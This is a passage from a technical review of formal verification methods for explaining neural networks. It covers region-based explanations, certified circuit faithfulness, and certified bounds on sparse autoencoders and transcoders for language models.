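The method works less well for the label "close". At (0.5, 0.4), the remaining inequalities are 0 ≤ x₁ − x₂ < 1/2. The lower limit is only the edge of the region, since the label is the same on both sides of it. A person would say that the inputs differ by less than a half, but the algorithm splits that reason into two, one for each region. Woods and colleagues call their answers minimally complete, which is true of them as descriptions of a region but can be false of them as explanations of a label.

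The "why not" algorithm first checks whether the alternative label occurs anywhere in the same region. For (0.9, 0.2) and the label "close", it does, and the algorithm returns the inequality that separates the two labels, again x₁ − x₂ > 1/2. If the label doesn't occur there, the algorithm checks the regions that result from switching one unit in the activation pattern, then two, and so on. When it finds a region where the alternative label is possible, it returns the inequalities on which that region and the original differ.

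Suppose we ask why (0.9, 0.2) isn't labelled "second is much larger". If we switch either unit alone, the only inputs left are on the diagonal, where v₂ is 0, so the label can't occur there. Switching both units leads to the triangle above the diagonal, where the label does occur, so the answer is that x₁ is greater than x₂. This is true, but reversing it isn't enough to get the other label, since (0.4, 0.5) has x₂ greater than x₁ and is still labelled "close". A complete answer would add the condition that separates the labels inside the new region.

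The example also shows why the number of switched units is a poor measure of distance, since the two triangles share an edge but their patterns differ in both units. A more serious problem is that the number of patterns to try grows quickly with each additional switch. A network with 300 units has 300 single switches, 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and most of these patterns may belong to no region. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is exponential but expect the search to end early in practice. They had control policies in mind and have released code, but they report no experiments and describe their discussion as purely theoretical. Experiments are still needed to show how long the search takes on a real controller and whether its operators would find the answers useful.

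The main alternative is to find all the regions first. Woods and colleagues describe one such method, PICE (Villani and colleagues, 2024), which gives exact and provably minimal counterfactual explanations, meaning statements of what would have to differ for the network to give a different label. However, listing all the regions takes too much computation for most networks. A faster version, PICE-Fast, gives approximate explanations with a lower bound on the probability that they are accurate. The region-by-region search avoids both the full list and the approximation, as long as it finds the alternative label nearby.

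A list of inequalities describing a region is hard to read, so Woods and colleagues suggest giving the region's corners instead, which show the range of each input. But reading the corners as ranges can lose the guarantee, because the ranges can include points outside the region. For example, the inputs labelled "first is much larger" form a triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). In that triangle x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.5, but the point (0.6, 0.4) lies within both ranges and is labelled "close". To keep the guarantee, the ranges must describe a box inside the region, such as x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≤ 0.2. Listing corners also becomes impractical with many inputs, because a box has 32 corners with five inputs and about 10²³⁶ with the 784 pixels of a small image.

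### Proposing a pattern and proving it

If full activation patterns cover too few inputs, one remedy is to specify the states of only some units. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) propose a partial pattern as the reason for an output, then use a verifier to check whether every input with that pattern gives that output. This is the closest precedent for the combined guarantee described in the first section.

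One version starts from the full pattern of an input and removes conditions as long as the proof still holds. In the running example, suppose we want a reason why (0.9, 0.2) is not labelled "second is much larger". The full pattern has the first unit on and the second off. The proof still holds without the condition on the first unit, because v₂ is 0 whenever the second unit is off. Dropping the other condition as well would let in (0.2, 0.9), which does get that label, so the reason is that the second unit is off. In a larger network, the procedure first drops whole layers, starting from the last, and then single units. It calls the verifier at most once for each layer and once for each unit in the widest layer, which is at most about 56 times for an ACAS Xu network.

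These patterns still describe single convex pieces of the input space, and Gopinath and colleagues found that they often cover very few inputs. Their second version constrains units in only one hidden layer, so a single pattern can cover many separate regions. To find such a pattern, they run the network on a large dataset, record which units in the layer are on, and train a decision tree to predict the output from these records. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule. They discard any rule with an exception in the data and try to prove the rest with Reluplex, starting with those that cover the most inputs. If a proof fails, they add conditions to the rule and try again.

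They tried this on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with 384,221 recorded inputs. Learning rules for all six layers took four and a half minutes. A fifth-layer rule for "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of the inputs, more than a quarter, but they couldn't prove it as it stood. Reluplex proved a modified version in five minutes, but that version fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units and lost much of the simplicity that had made the rule attractive. They also proved 3,600 patterns of the narrower kind, at about a minute each. Together these covered 5,532 recorded inputs, or roughly one and a half per proof.

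The patterns were more successful as intermediate steps in other proofs. To show that every input in a set A leads to "clear of conflict", one can prove that every input in A produces a given pattern and that the pattern guarantees this output. This took 7 minutes for one such property, compared with 31 for Reluplex alone. For two others, no single pattern covered all the recorded inputs in A, so the team split A into pieces and checked them in parallel. For one of these properties, the slowest piece took 2 hours and 10 minutes, while Reluplex alone had run out of time after 12 hours. Some of that gain came from using more processors at once.

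Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned the method into a tool that uses the newer verifier Marabou and accepts rules with numerical thresholds as well as on/off conditions. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, the tool took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covered 4,332 training images. But the rule concerned the network's last layer, which has one unit for each of the ten digits. It requires the unit for 5 to be above about 2,203 and sets upper limits on all the others, nearly all below that value. Proving that such inputs are labelled 5 is easy because the rule almost restates the conclusion. The 2019 paper had warned that rules too close to the output would be uninteresting.

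A more informative rule, for the digit 2, used on/off conditions in the preceding layer. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three. Both proofs cover only inputs whose pixels and hidden values stay within the ranges found among the training images that satisfy the rule. A new image could satisfy the rule but have no guarantee because it falls outside those ranges.

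The tool can also learn rules for much larger models, but without proofs. It found a rule for when CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, would classify a car or truck correctly. The rule had no exceptions among the training images, but was right for only 67% of the test images it applied to. Patterns that seem to explain a model's behavior can fail on new inputs, which is the best argument for requiring a proof.

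### What listing every region can prove

With a full list of regions, a verifier can check each one in turn instead of guessing which activation patterns matter. The same list gives an exact formula for the network's output at every input in the set.

The usual way to build the list is to start in one region, find which inequalities form its actual boundary, cross each boundary into the neighboring region, and repeat until no new regions turn up. Vincent and Schwager's tool, Reachable Polyhedral Marching, works this way, and Woods and colleagues base their search on the same idea. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the process by handling one layer at a time. The first layer divides the input set into regions, and the second divides each of those without affecting the others, so separate processor cores can work on them at the same time. Where several units switch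 at the same boundary, as in the running example, Hyperlyve switches them together.

They timed both tools on a 64-core processor, with a limit of one hour:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | Reachable Polyhedral Marching | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 s | 4.6 s |
| Simulated lunar lander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 s | 4.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350 s | 8.0 s |
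| Aircraft taxiing | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | 78 s |
| Aerospace control | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | 940 s |

The number of units is a poor predictor of the number of regions, which also depends on the number of inputs, the weights and the input set. Counting regions is intractable in general, but listing them all is now practical for small controllers, and takes eight seconds for an ACAS Xu network.

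Yarbrough and colleagues use the list to prove that a controlled system is stable, meaning that it settles at a chosen resting point from any starting state in a given set. The standard method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves, much as a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. Hyperlyve trains a small ReLU network V to be such a function, then checks it region by region.

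The first check is that V is positive away from the resting point. Since V is linear on each region, its lowest value there is at a corner, so it is enough to check the corners. The second is that V always falls. If the system moves with velocity f(x), the rate at which V changes is

$$\nabla V \cdot f(x),$$

where ∇V, the list of V's slopes, is constant within a region. The only curved part left is f, which Hyperlyve encloses between linear bounds, splitting the region further if they are too loose. If a check fails, the failing points go back into the training data and the process starts again.

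For a simulated robot arm with four state variables, V had 42 hidden units and 3,010 regions. Hyperlyve checked the finished function in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN, using a powerful GPU, did not finish within the one-hour limit. On models of an epidemic with seven to ten variables, Hyperlyve took just over three seconds and α,β-CROWN again ran out of time. These results are an exception to the pattern in the previous section, where verifiers became faster by examining fewer regions. α,β-CROWN had to bound V and the system's motion together, and its bounds became loose. Fixing the region first makes V exactly linear, which justifies the time spent listing the regions when there are only a few thousand.

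Listing the regions isn't always faster. On a three-variable system with 10,868 regions, another verifier, Vibecheck, took 8.4 seconds, while Hyperlyve took 11.7. The proofs also leave out a box extending 10⁻⁶ in each direction around the resting point, and Hyperlyve skips regions too thin for its numerical tolerance. A certificate in exact arithmetic would have to cover those thin regions too.

Hyperlyve lists the linear regions of V, a second network trained to supply the proof. The controllers in these tests, for the robot arm and a pendulum, use tanh and have no linear regions. Hyperlyve therefore gives a strong guarantee about the controller's behaviour, but doesn't explain how the controller computes its commands.

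### When a list of inequalities explains something

The explanation of a single region can be short when the network has few inputs. Most of the inequalities that define a region are redundant, which eases Woods and colleagues' worry that the list grows with the number of units. Yarbrough and colleagues cite a geometric result that regions cut out by flat boundaries have, on average, at most twice as many faces as there are inputs. For ACAS Xu that means about ten inequalities, each stated in terms of distances, angles and speeds that a pilot would recognise. For a small image it could mean over 1,500 inequalities, each with 784 coefficients. OpenBox's results suggest that sparse weights would help, but a pixel's brightness would still mean little by itself.

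A short explanation of one region is only a small part of an explanation of the network. The full list for ACAS Xu contains 39,835 formulas, each exact and with its own boundaries. A reader could use the list to answer any question about a particular input, but nobody could learn the network's general policy by reading it. Merging regions that lead to the same decision would shorten the list, but the merged regions would lose the single formula that made each original region easy to understand. Sceptics of this view also question whether the boundaries correspond to concepts people use.

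The best evidence that inequalities can explain something comes from the property-inference work on ACAS Xu. Gopinath and colleagues took an input that satisfied one of their rules and removed the conditions on its five values one at a time, using a verifier to check that the rule still held. They found that with the other aircraft 48,608 feet away and both angles fixed, the advice was "clear of conflict" whatever the two speeds were. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property they hadn't known about. It is easy to state, but it covers only one exact distance and one pair of angles.

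They also looked for boxes inside the patterns, which allow more of the inputs to vary. One such box gives "clear of conflict" for distances between 31,900 and 37,976 feet, with ranges for the bearing and the aircraft's own speed, and fixed values for the intruder's heading and speed. When a box comes from a proved pattern, the guarantee holds for every point in it. Some boxes shown to the experts came from patterns that many inputs supported but Reluplex couldn't prove within 12 hours, so expert approval alone doesn't show that a statement has been proved.

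In both cases, the useful explanation came from discarding most of what the region's inequalities specify and keeping a simpler condition that still guarantees the output. Hyperlyve's stability proofs go further, because an engineer can understand one without looking at any regions. The idea that a quantity like energy keeps falling comes from control theory, and the regions are used to check that it falls everywhere.

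## The view that verifiers should certify circuits

Many researchers already explain networks with circuits, without considering the borders between linear regions. One circuit can describe a network's behaviour across many regions, so it avoids the long lists of formulas that limit the region-based approach. But the usual evidence for a circuit is only that its outputs roughly agree with the full network's on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove a bound on the faithfulness gap δ over a whole input set. The linear regions matter only for the verifier's calculations, so people don't have to read them.

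### Proving that a circuit matches its network

A verifier normally checks one network, whereas faithfulness is a statement about two. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a siamese encoding. They copy the circuit, fix everything outside it at constant values c, and stack the copy beside the full network so that both receive the same input. This gives one larger network with two sets of outputs. The circuit is input-robust if

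$$\lVert f_C(x \mid c) - f(x)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

where f is the network, f_C is the circuit, and X is usually a set of small boxes around a few chosen inputs. Stacking two ReLU networks gives another ReLU network, so a complete verifier can settle the question exactly.

The shared input makes the bound much tighter. In the running example, let the circuit keep the first unit and set the second to zero, and consider inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.4). There z = x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The network outputs at most 0.3 and the circuit at least 0, so bounding them separately allows a difference of 0.3. In the stacked network, the verifier can take the upper lines for the network's two units and subtract the lower line for the circuit's copy:

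$$(0.75z + 0.075) + (0.075 - 0.25z) - \alpha z \;=\; 0.15 + (0.5-\alpha)z.$$

With α = 0.5 the bound is 0.15, half as large. Splitting on the sign of z gives the true maximum, 0.1.

Fixing the rest of the network at constants is somewhat arbitrary, since a unit might never output zero, or its average, on real inputs. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property, patching robustness. The circuit runs on a fixed input x₀, while the other units take the values they would have on another input x′ from a chosen set. The circuit's output must stay within δ of f(x₀) for every x′ in that set. To check this, they run the full network on x′ and add connections that copy its values into the units outside the circuit. A version with three copies checks both properties at once.

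How much patching robustness shows about a circuit depends on the set of inputs the patches come from. At (0.9, 0.2), a circuit with only the first unit is exactly right if the patches come from inputs within 0.1 of that point, because the second unit is off for all of them. If they come from the whole square, the error can reach 1. If the set contains only x₀, the patches are the network's own values, so even an empty circuit passes. The set must be wide enough that the patched values don't supply the answer.

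### Proofs about input features

The idea of removing parts while a proof still holds comes from earlier work on explaining single predictions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, use the term abductive explanation for a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the label, like the pixel sets that Elsaleh and colleagues searched for in traffic signs. The paper's example is a network with inputs of 0 or 1 that gives label 1 when max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is positive, which happens when at least one input is 1. For the input (1, 0), letting x₁ vary allows (0, 0), which changes the label, so x₁ must stay in the explanation. Letting x₂ vary allows only (1, 1), which has the same label, so x₂ can be removed and the explanation is x₁ = 1.

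Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate the need for this guarantee with two fictional loan applicants. A bank's AI refuses one and approves the other, but both decisions get the same explanation, that the applicant's age and income fall in certain ranges. Two abductive explanations can't conflict this way, because the same conditions can't guarantee both decisions. They cite experiments in which similar conflicts occurred up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models.

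These proofs are hard to find for neural networks. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, sees no observable improvement since 2019 in computing explanations that hold whatever values the other features take. Researchers, including Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, have turned instead to explanations that hold only within some distance of the original input.

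*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this idea to images. The method goes through the pixels in turn and uses a verifier to check whether the label could change if the current pixel, and all those already found irrelevant, changed by up to ε. If the label could change, the pixel is added to the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample is an altered image that shows why the pixel is needed. Otherwise, the pixel is classed as irrelevant. For a handwritten 2, the explanation included some of the dark background as well as the stroke, since the absence of ink can also distinguish one digit from another. The order in which the pixels are checked can greatly affect the size of the explanation. If no change within ε alters the label, the explanation is empty, so the method is least informative where the network is most robust.

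Abductive explanations depend only on a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same abductive explanations, even if they work differently inside. Their circuits can differ, which is the main reason to certify circuits as well.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to interpret, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that combines six components by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components are

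$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0.$$

The duplicates cancel, so the network computes x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also computes x₂ on all four possible inputs when every component outside the circuit is set to 0.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
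| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The paper mistakenly gives v₁ to v₅ as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. The circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five breaks it.

The basic search is greedy. It starts from the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves it out if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still faithful. The search repeats until a full pass removes nothing, which guarantees a locally minimal circuit but can take up to about n² proofs for n components. A binary search needs about log n proofs but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

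Greedy search can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps them all, even though the last term alone gives the same output.

This can't happen if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. In that case greedy search always finds a subset-minimal circuit.

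*Proof.* Suppose the search returns C, but some smaller circuit C′ inside C is also faithful. Pick a component that is in C but not in C′. When the search tried to remove it, the remaining circuit still contained all of C′, so by monotonicity that circuit was faithful. The search would then have removed the component, which contradicts its being in C. ∎

Abductive explanations are automatically monotonic, because fixing more features only narrows the set of inputs to check. Circuits need not be monotonic, since in the toy network v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

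Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both input and patching robustness restores monotonicity under two conditions. The patching set must contain the input set, and the network's activations must be "closed under concatenation". This means that if some units take certain values on one input in the patching set, and other units take certain values on another, then a single input in the set produces all those values together. Adding a unit to the circuit replaces its patched value with the value it computes for the current input. Under these conditions, that value was already among the allowed patches, so the verifier has already covered every output the larger circuit can produce.

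The second condition is demanding, and the running example violates it. Suppose both sets consist of the inputs within 0.1 of the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the network's output always lies between 0.8 and 1. An empty circuit takes both units' values from a single input, so its output also lies between 0.8 and 1, and it is faithful with δ = 0.2. If the circuit contains only the first unit and runs on (1, 0), that unit outputs 1. The second unit's value is also 1 if it is patched in from (0, 1), so the circuit outputs 2 where the network outputs 1. Greedy search starts with both units, cannot remove either on its own, and so never reaches the empty circuit.

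Units in a real network also depend on a shared input, so I expect the condition to fail often. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking it for the networks they tested. This puts only the minimality of their circuits in doubt, since the faithfulness proofs don't depend on the condition.

Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Call a group of components a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. Suppose a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains A and at least one of B and C. Removing components one at a time reveals the blocking set {A}, so the smallest faithful circuit has at least one component. Removing pairs also reveals {B, C}. A smallest set that includes a member of each, called a minimum hitting set, has two components, such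 as {A, B}. If the verifier proves this circuit faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe the same duality between sets of input features that guarantee a label and sets whose change can alter it.

Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images of handwritten digits, removing groups of up to three components. Each image took thousands of verifier calls, which they spread over 14 parallel workers. No greedy circuit was smaller than the hitting-set bound, and some matched it. They excluded one case in which the procedure returned an empty circuit. An empty circuit gives the network's score for another nearby image, so it passes whenever that score varies by no more than δ.

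### Results on image networks

The main experiments used four small networks. Three classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and the fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images. The components were single units in the MNIST network. In the others they were convolutional filters, each of which detects one pattern across the image. Each circuit was based on three test images, which for the classifiers all came from the same class. The circuit had to stay faithful even if every pixel changed by up to a small amount, between 0.001 and 0.015 depending on the network. Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search twice, once checking faithfulness only on the three images and once requiring a proof that it held for all the allowed changes.

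| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

(The paper lists 31 components for MNIST, but the network's layers of 13, 11 and 10 units add up to 34.)

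All the certified circuits were necessarily robust, because the search removed a component only when it had a proof. They were 2% to 26% larger on average than the sampled ones. The sampled search took under a third of a second on average, while certification took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit. The percentages leave out sampled circuits whose robustness the verifier couldn't settle in time, which made up at most 5% for any network.

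These results show that agreement on three images is poor evidence of agreement on nearby images. They don't show that only a proof would help, because the sampled search didn't include altered images. A search that also tested random or adversarial changes would be a fairer comparison, and would probably do better while using a small fraction of the computation that certification needs.

The tolerances were also generous. For the classifiers, the test compared only the score for the correct label and allowed it to differ by up to 2 (5 for traffic signs). A circuit could pass and still give a different label, so these certificates don't support the transfer rule from the first section, which needs a bound on the other scores too. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues tried requiring all ten scores to stay within 4. Certified circuits then averaged 28 of the 34 units, and only 6% of sampled circuits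 were robust.

Wider input sets have a similar effect. When the allowed change per pixel on MNIST rose from 0.005 to 0.05, certified circuits grew from 14.5 units to 28.8, and none of the sampled circuits were robust at the larger distance. For TaxiNet, even a change of 0.01 required 7.9 of the 8 filters on average, so the circuit was nearly the whole network and explained very little.

In the patching experiments, the alternatives to certification were to set the missing components to zero or to their average over 100 training images.

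| Network | Zero patching: size, robust | Mean patching: size, robust | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The verifier timed out on 31% of the CIFAR-10 checks and 12% of the MNIST checks, and the robustness figures exclude these cases. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 66 of 72 filters, partly because the tolerance there was only 0.1.

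On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, probably in part because the test was easy. The patches came from images within 0.01 of the original, so the units left out of the circuit still had nearly correct values. Certified circuits shrank to 11.3 units with patches from within 0.005 and grew to 23.2 with patches from within 0.05.

### Other inputs and other examples

The guarantee for a certified circuit covers only the boxes around its three images. Another three images of the same digit may produce a different circuit, so the 100 MNIST circuits together don't explain how the network recognises digits.

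Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the dependence on examples directly. They take any method for finding circuits and run it many times, each time deleting every example from the dataset with probability p. If a component appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, it goes into the circuit, and if it is absent from more than that fraction, it stays out. The procedure makes no decision about the rest. With high statistical confidence, each decision would stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

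$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, r is 5. For the class "African crocodile", the stable circuit kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out neurons that respond to birds, presumably because birds appeared in only some of the photographs.

Because this method only reruns the search and never analyses the network's equations, it works on much larger models, including GPT-2. But its guarantee does not cover the faithfulness gap. Anani and colleagues used ordinary testing to measure how well their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. One could in principle choose a circuit with their procedure and then use a verifier to bound its gap, at least for a small network.

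### What the parts of a circuit mean

A proof that a circuit is faithful doesn't establish what the circuit's components do. In the exclusive-or network, someone who sees only v₁ will conclude that the network copies x₂, while someone who sees v₂ and v₄ will conclude that it computes x₂ from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. Both circuits are exactly faithful and subset-minimal, so proving those properties gives no reason to prefer one account over the other.

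Hadad and colleagues informally examined what some filters contribute. For one photograph of a bird, the certified circuit had one more first-layer filter than the sampled circuit. This extra filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where an adversarial change to the image was concentrated, while the three filters shared by both circuits gave negative or near-zero values there. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the extra filter may help stabilise the network's response. If so, it helps explain how the network withstands small changes, and may have little to do with how the network recognises birds. On MNIST, the average number of units that appeared only in the certified circuit rose from 2.6 to 16.1 as the allowed change grew from 0.005 to 0.05, so this part of the explanation can become larger than the original explanation.

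One remedy is to prove that a circuit agrees with the network and also makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* requires this, using programs such as one that matches a closing quotation mark to its opener. A person can read the program, so the proof covers what the circuit does as well as which parts it contains. At the size of GPT-2, though, this worked only after the researcher had rebuilt parts of the model so that the verifier could handle them.

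## Certified interpretations of language models

The circuit that *Towards Verifiable Transformers* proved correct in its rebuilt model has only three connections, and checking it took about 67 seconds. Two papers from September 2026 leave the models as their developers trained them, and try to prove bounds over continuous sets of activations. Ladner and Althoff bound the faithfulness gap of replacement networks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how attention heads divide their attention between words. (This is a different team from the one behind CROWN.)

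### Bounding the gap at one layer

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every attention layer and MLP adds its output to that vector. In GPT-2 it has 768 coordinates. Ladner and Althoff call a sparse autoencoder (which rebuilds this vector) or a transcoder (which imitates the MLP) δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of such vectors if, for every h in H,

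$$\lVert h - SAE(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lVert MLP(h) - TC(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

respectively, where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any coordinate. They call a replacement network faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but set no threshold.

To build H, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles and picked one word in each, preferring words with many meanings. They then reworded the text before that word in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, or having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. Running the model on the reworded versions gave a range of values for each coordinate at the chosen word, and H is the box with those ranges. This box contains many combinations of values that no sentence produces, so the certified δ can be larger than any real rewording requires.

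The next step resembles the siamese encoding that Hadad and colleagues used for circuits. The MLP and the transcoder receive the same input and the verifier subtracts their outputs, giving a difference network

$$f(h) = MLP(h) - TC(h).$$

If every coordinate of f stays between −δ and δ on H, the transcoder is δ-equivalent to the MLP. For an autoencoder, h replaces MLP(h).

The verifier encloses f with zonotopes, giving each nonlinear unit a slope, an offset and an error interval. This is difficult because the replacement network is wide. GPT-2's transcoder has 24,576 features, and if each added its own error symbol, the zonotope would need more than 600 million numbers. For the autoencoder of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, it would need over 17 billion.

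Ladner and Althoff avoid building this zonotope. A feature's slope, offset and error depend only on the range of the number arriving at it. Because H is a box and that number is an affine function of h, simple interval arithmetic gives the exact range in advance. With slopes m, offsets t and errors e, the transcoder becomes

$$TC(h) = \underbrace{W_{dec}\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,W_{enc}}_{M}\,h + W_{dec}\big(\mathrm{diag}(m)\,b_{enc} + t + e\big) + b_{dec}.$$

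The matrix M is 768 × 768 regardless of the number of features. The errors reduce to one interval per output coordinate, which keeps everything needed to compute δ because δ depends only on the range of each coordinate.

The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows the reduction on a small scale. Treat its units as two transcoder features and let z = x₁ − x₂ run from −0.1 to 0.3. The slopes are 0.75 and 0.25, and adding the two enclosures gives

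$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = 0.5\,z + 0.075 + e,\qquad |e|\le 0.075.$$

The two features are now combined into one slope, one offset and one error. If the MLP's enclosure also has a slope near 0.5, the z terms nearly cancel in the subtraction, and the bound depends mainly on the offsets and errors.

For GPT-2, this cuts the time and memory needed for the transcoder by a factor of about 32. The MLP has no such shortcut, but it is much narrower. A search with up to 12 verifier calls then finds the smallest δ that passes. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop with a graphics card, so covering 200 test sentences at all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take roughly 56 hours. Ladner and Althoff also used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check that their added steps are sound.

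### What the bounds show

Ladner and Althoff first tested how much rewording can change an interpretation. They compared the 20 strongest features for the original sentence with the 20 strongest at the worst point they could find in the box. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. They tested nine replacement networks for five model families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

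The overlap, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across networks when only one word changed, and from 0.13 to 0.54 when the whole sentence changed. An overlap of 0.54 means the lists share about 14 of their 20 features, and 0.13 means they share fewer than five.

This doesn't prove that the replacement networks are wrong, because the underlying model can itself treat two similar sentences differently, and a faithful explanation should then change too. The model changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements. Stability also needs to be paired with a bound on δ, since a replacement network with the same few features always on would be perfectly stable but useless.

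For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified δ was typically below 1, about as much as rewording changed the model's own residual stream. δ grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders, which have a harder task. The lower bound that Ladner and Althoff found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so a loose verifier can't fully explain the increase. They conclude that the replacement networks for later layers are arguably too unfaithful to support meaningful interpretations.

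A different kind of guarantee gives a different picture of depth. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run normally. They then bound the original model's average loss on new text by adding

- the loss of the patched model
- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes
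- a penalty for inputs that need features absent from an earlier calibration sample
- a margin for sampling error.

On Llama-3-8B, later layers were substantially easier to certify. On GPT-2, depth made much less difference.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Ladner and Althoff's δ is the raw error in a coordinate, regardless of its effect on the output. The loss depends on how the remaining layers transform that error, and fewer layers remain to amplify it after a late layer. So a larger δ in a later layer need not mean a worse explanation of the model's output. However, a bound on average loss doesn't rule out complete failure on any particular input. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's standard is also low, since they count a bound as informative if it beats guessing uniformly among all possible tokens.

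### What the Llama results cover

Ladner and Althoff regard extending their method beyond GPT-2 as mainly an engineering task, and an appendix reports results for Llama 3.2 1B. The appendix certifies only the sparse autoencoder, which the verifier compares with the residual stream, so the proof does not cover the model's SwiGLU MLPs. The results for Gemma and Qwen also leave out the MLPs. The paper encloses only GPT-2's MLPs, which use GELU.

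The Llama autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features and sets the rest to zero, so whether one feature is on depends on all the others. The verifier computes the lowest and highest values the cutoff for being kept could take, then sorts the features into those that always pass, never pass or might pass. For each output coordinate, it assumes the remaining places go to the undecided features with the most extreme effect.

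| Rewording | Undecided features | Gap found by search | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Whole sentence | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The gaps are medians at layer 1 and are fairly small, but in the last row the verifier could classify only about 35 features as always passing or never passing. One can therefore prove that the autoencoder's output is accurate while proving almost nothing about which features produce it, so a small δ doesn't certify the features an auditor reads.

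### Training for a smaller gap

If a replacement network is hard to certify, its developers can retrain it with certification in mind. Koller, Ladner and Althoff developed one way of doing this in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024). Ordinary training runs the network on individual points. Set-based training passes a whole zonotope through it and adds the size of the output set to the loss:

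$$(1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{centre} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{size}.$$

The first term is the usual error at the centre of the set, and τ sets the weight given to the set's size. Because the volume of a zonotope is slow to compute, the method measures size by the norm of the matrix that lists the zonotope's line segments.

Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder this way with τ = 0.1. The certified bound fell by about 90%, to a median of about 50. They also report that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, but this is the same reduction compounded over 768 coordinates.

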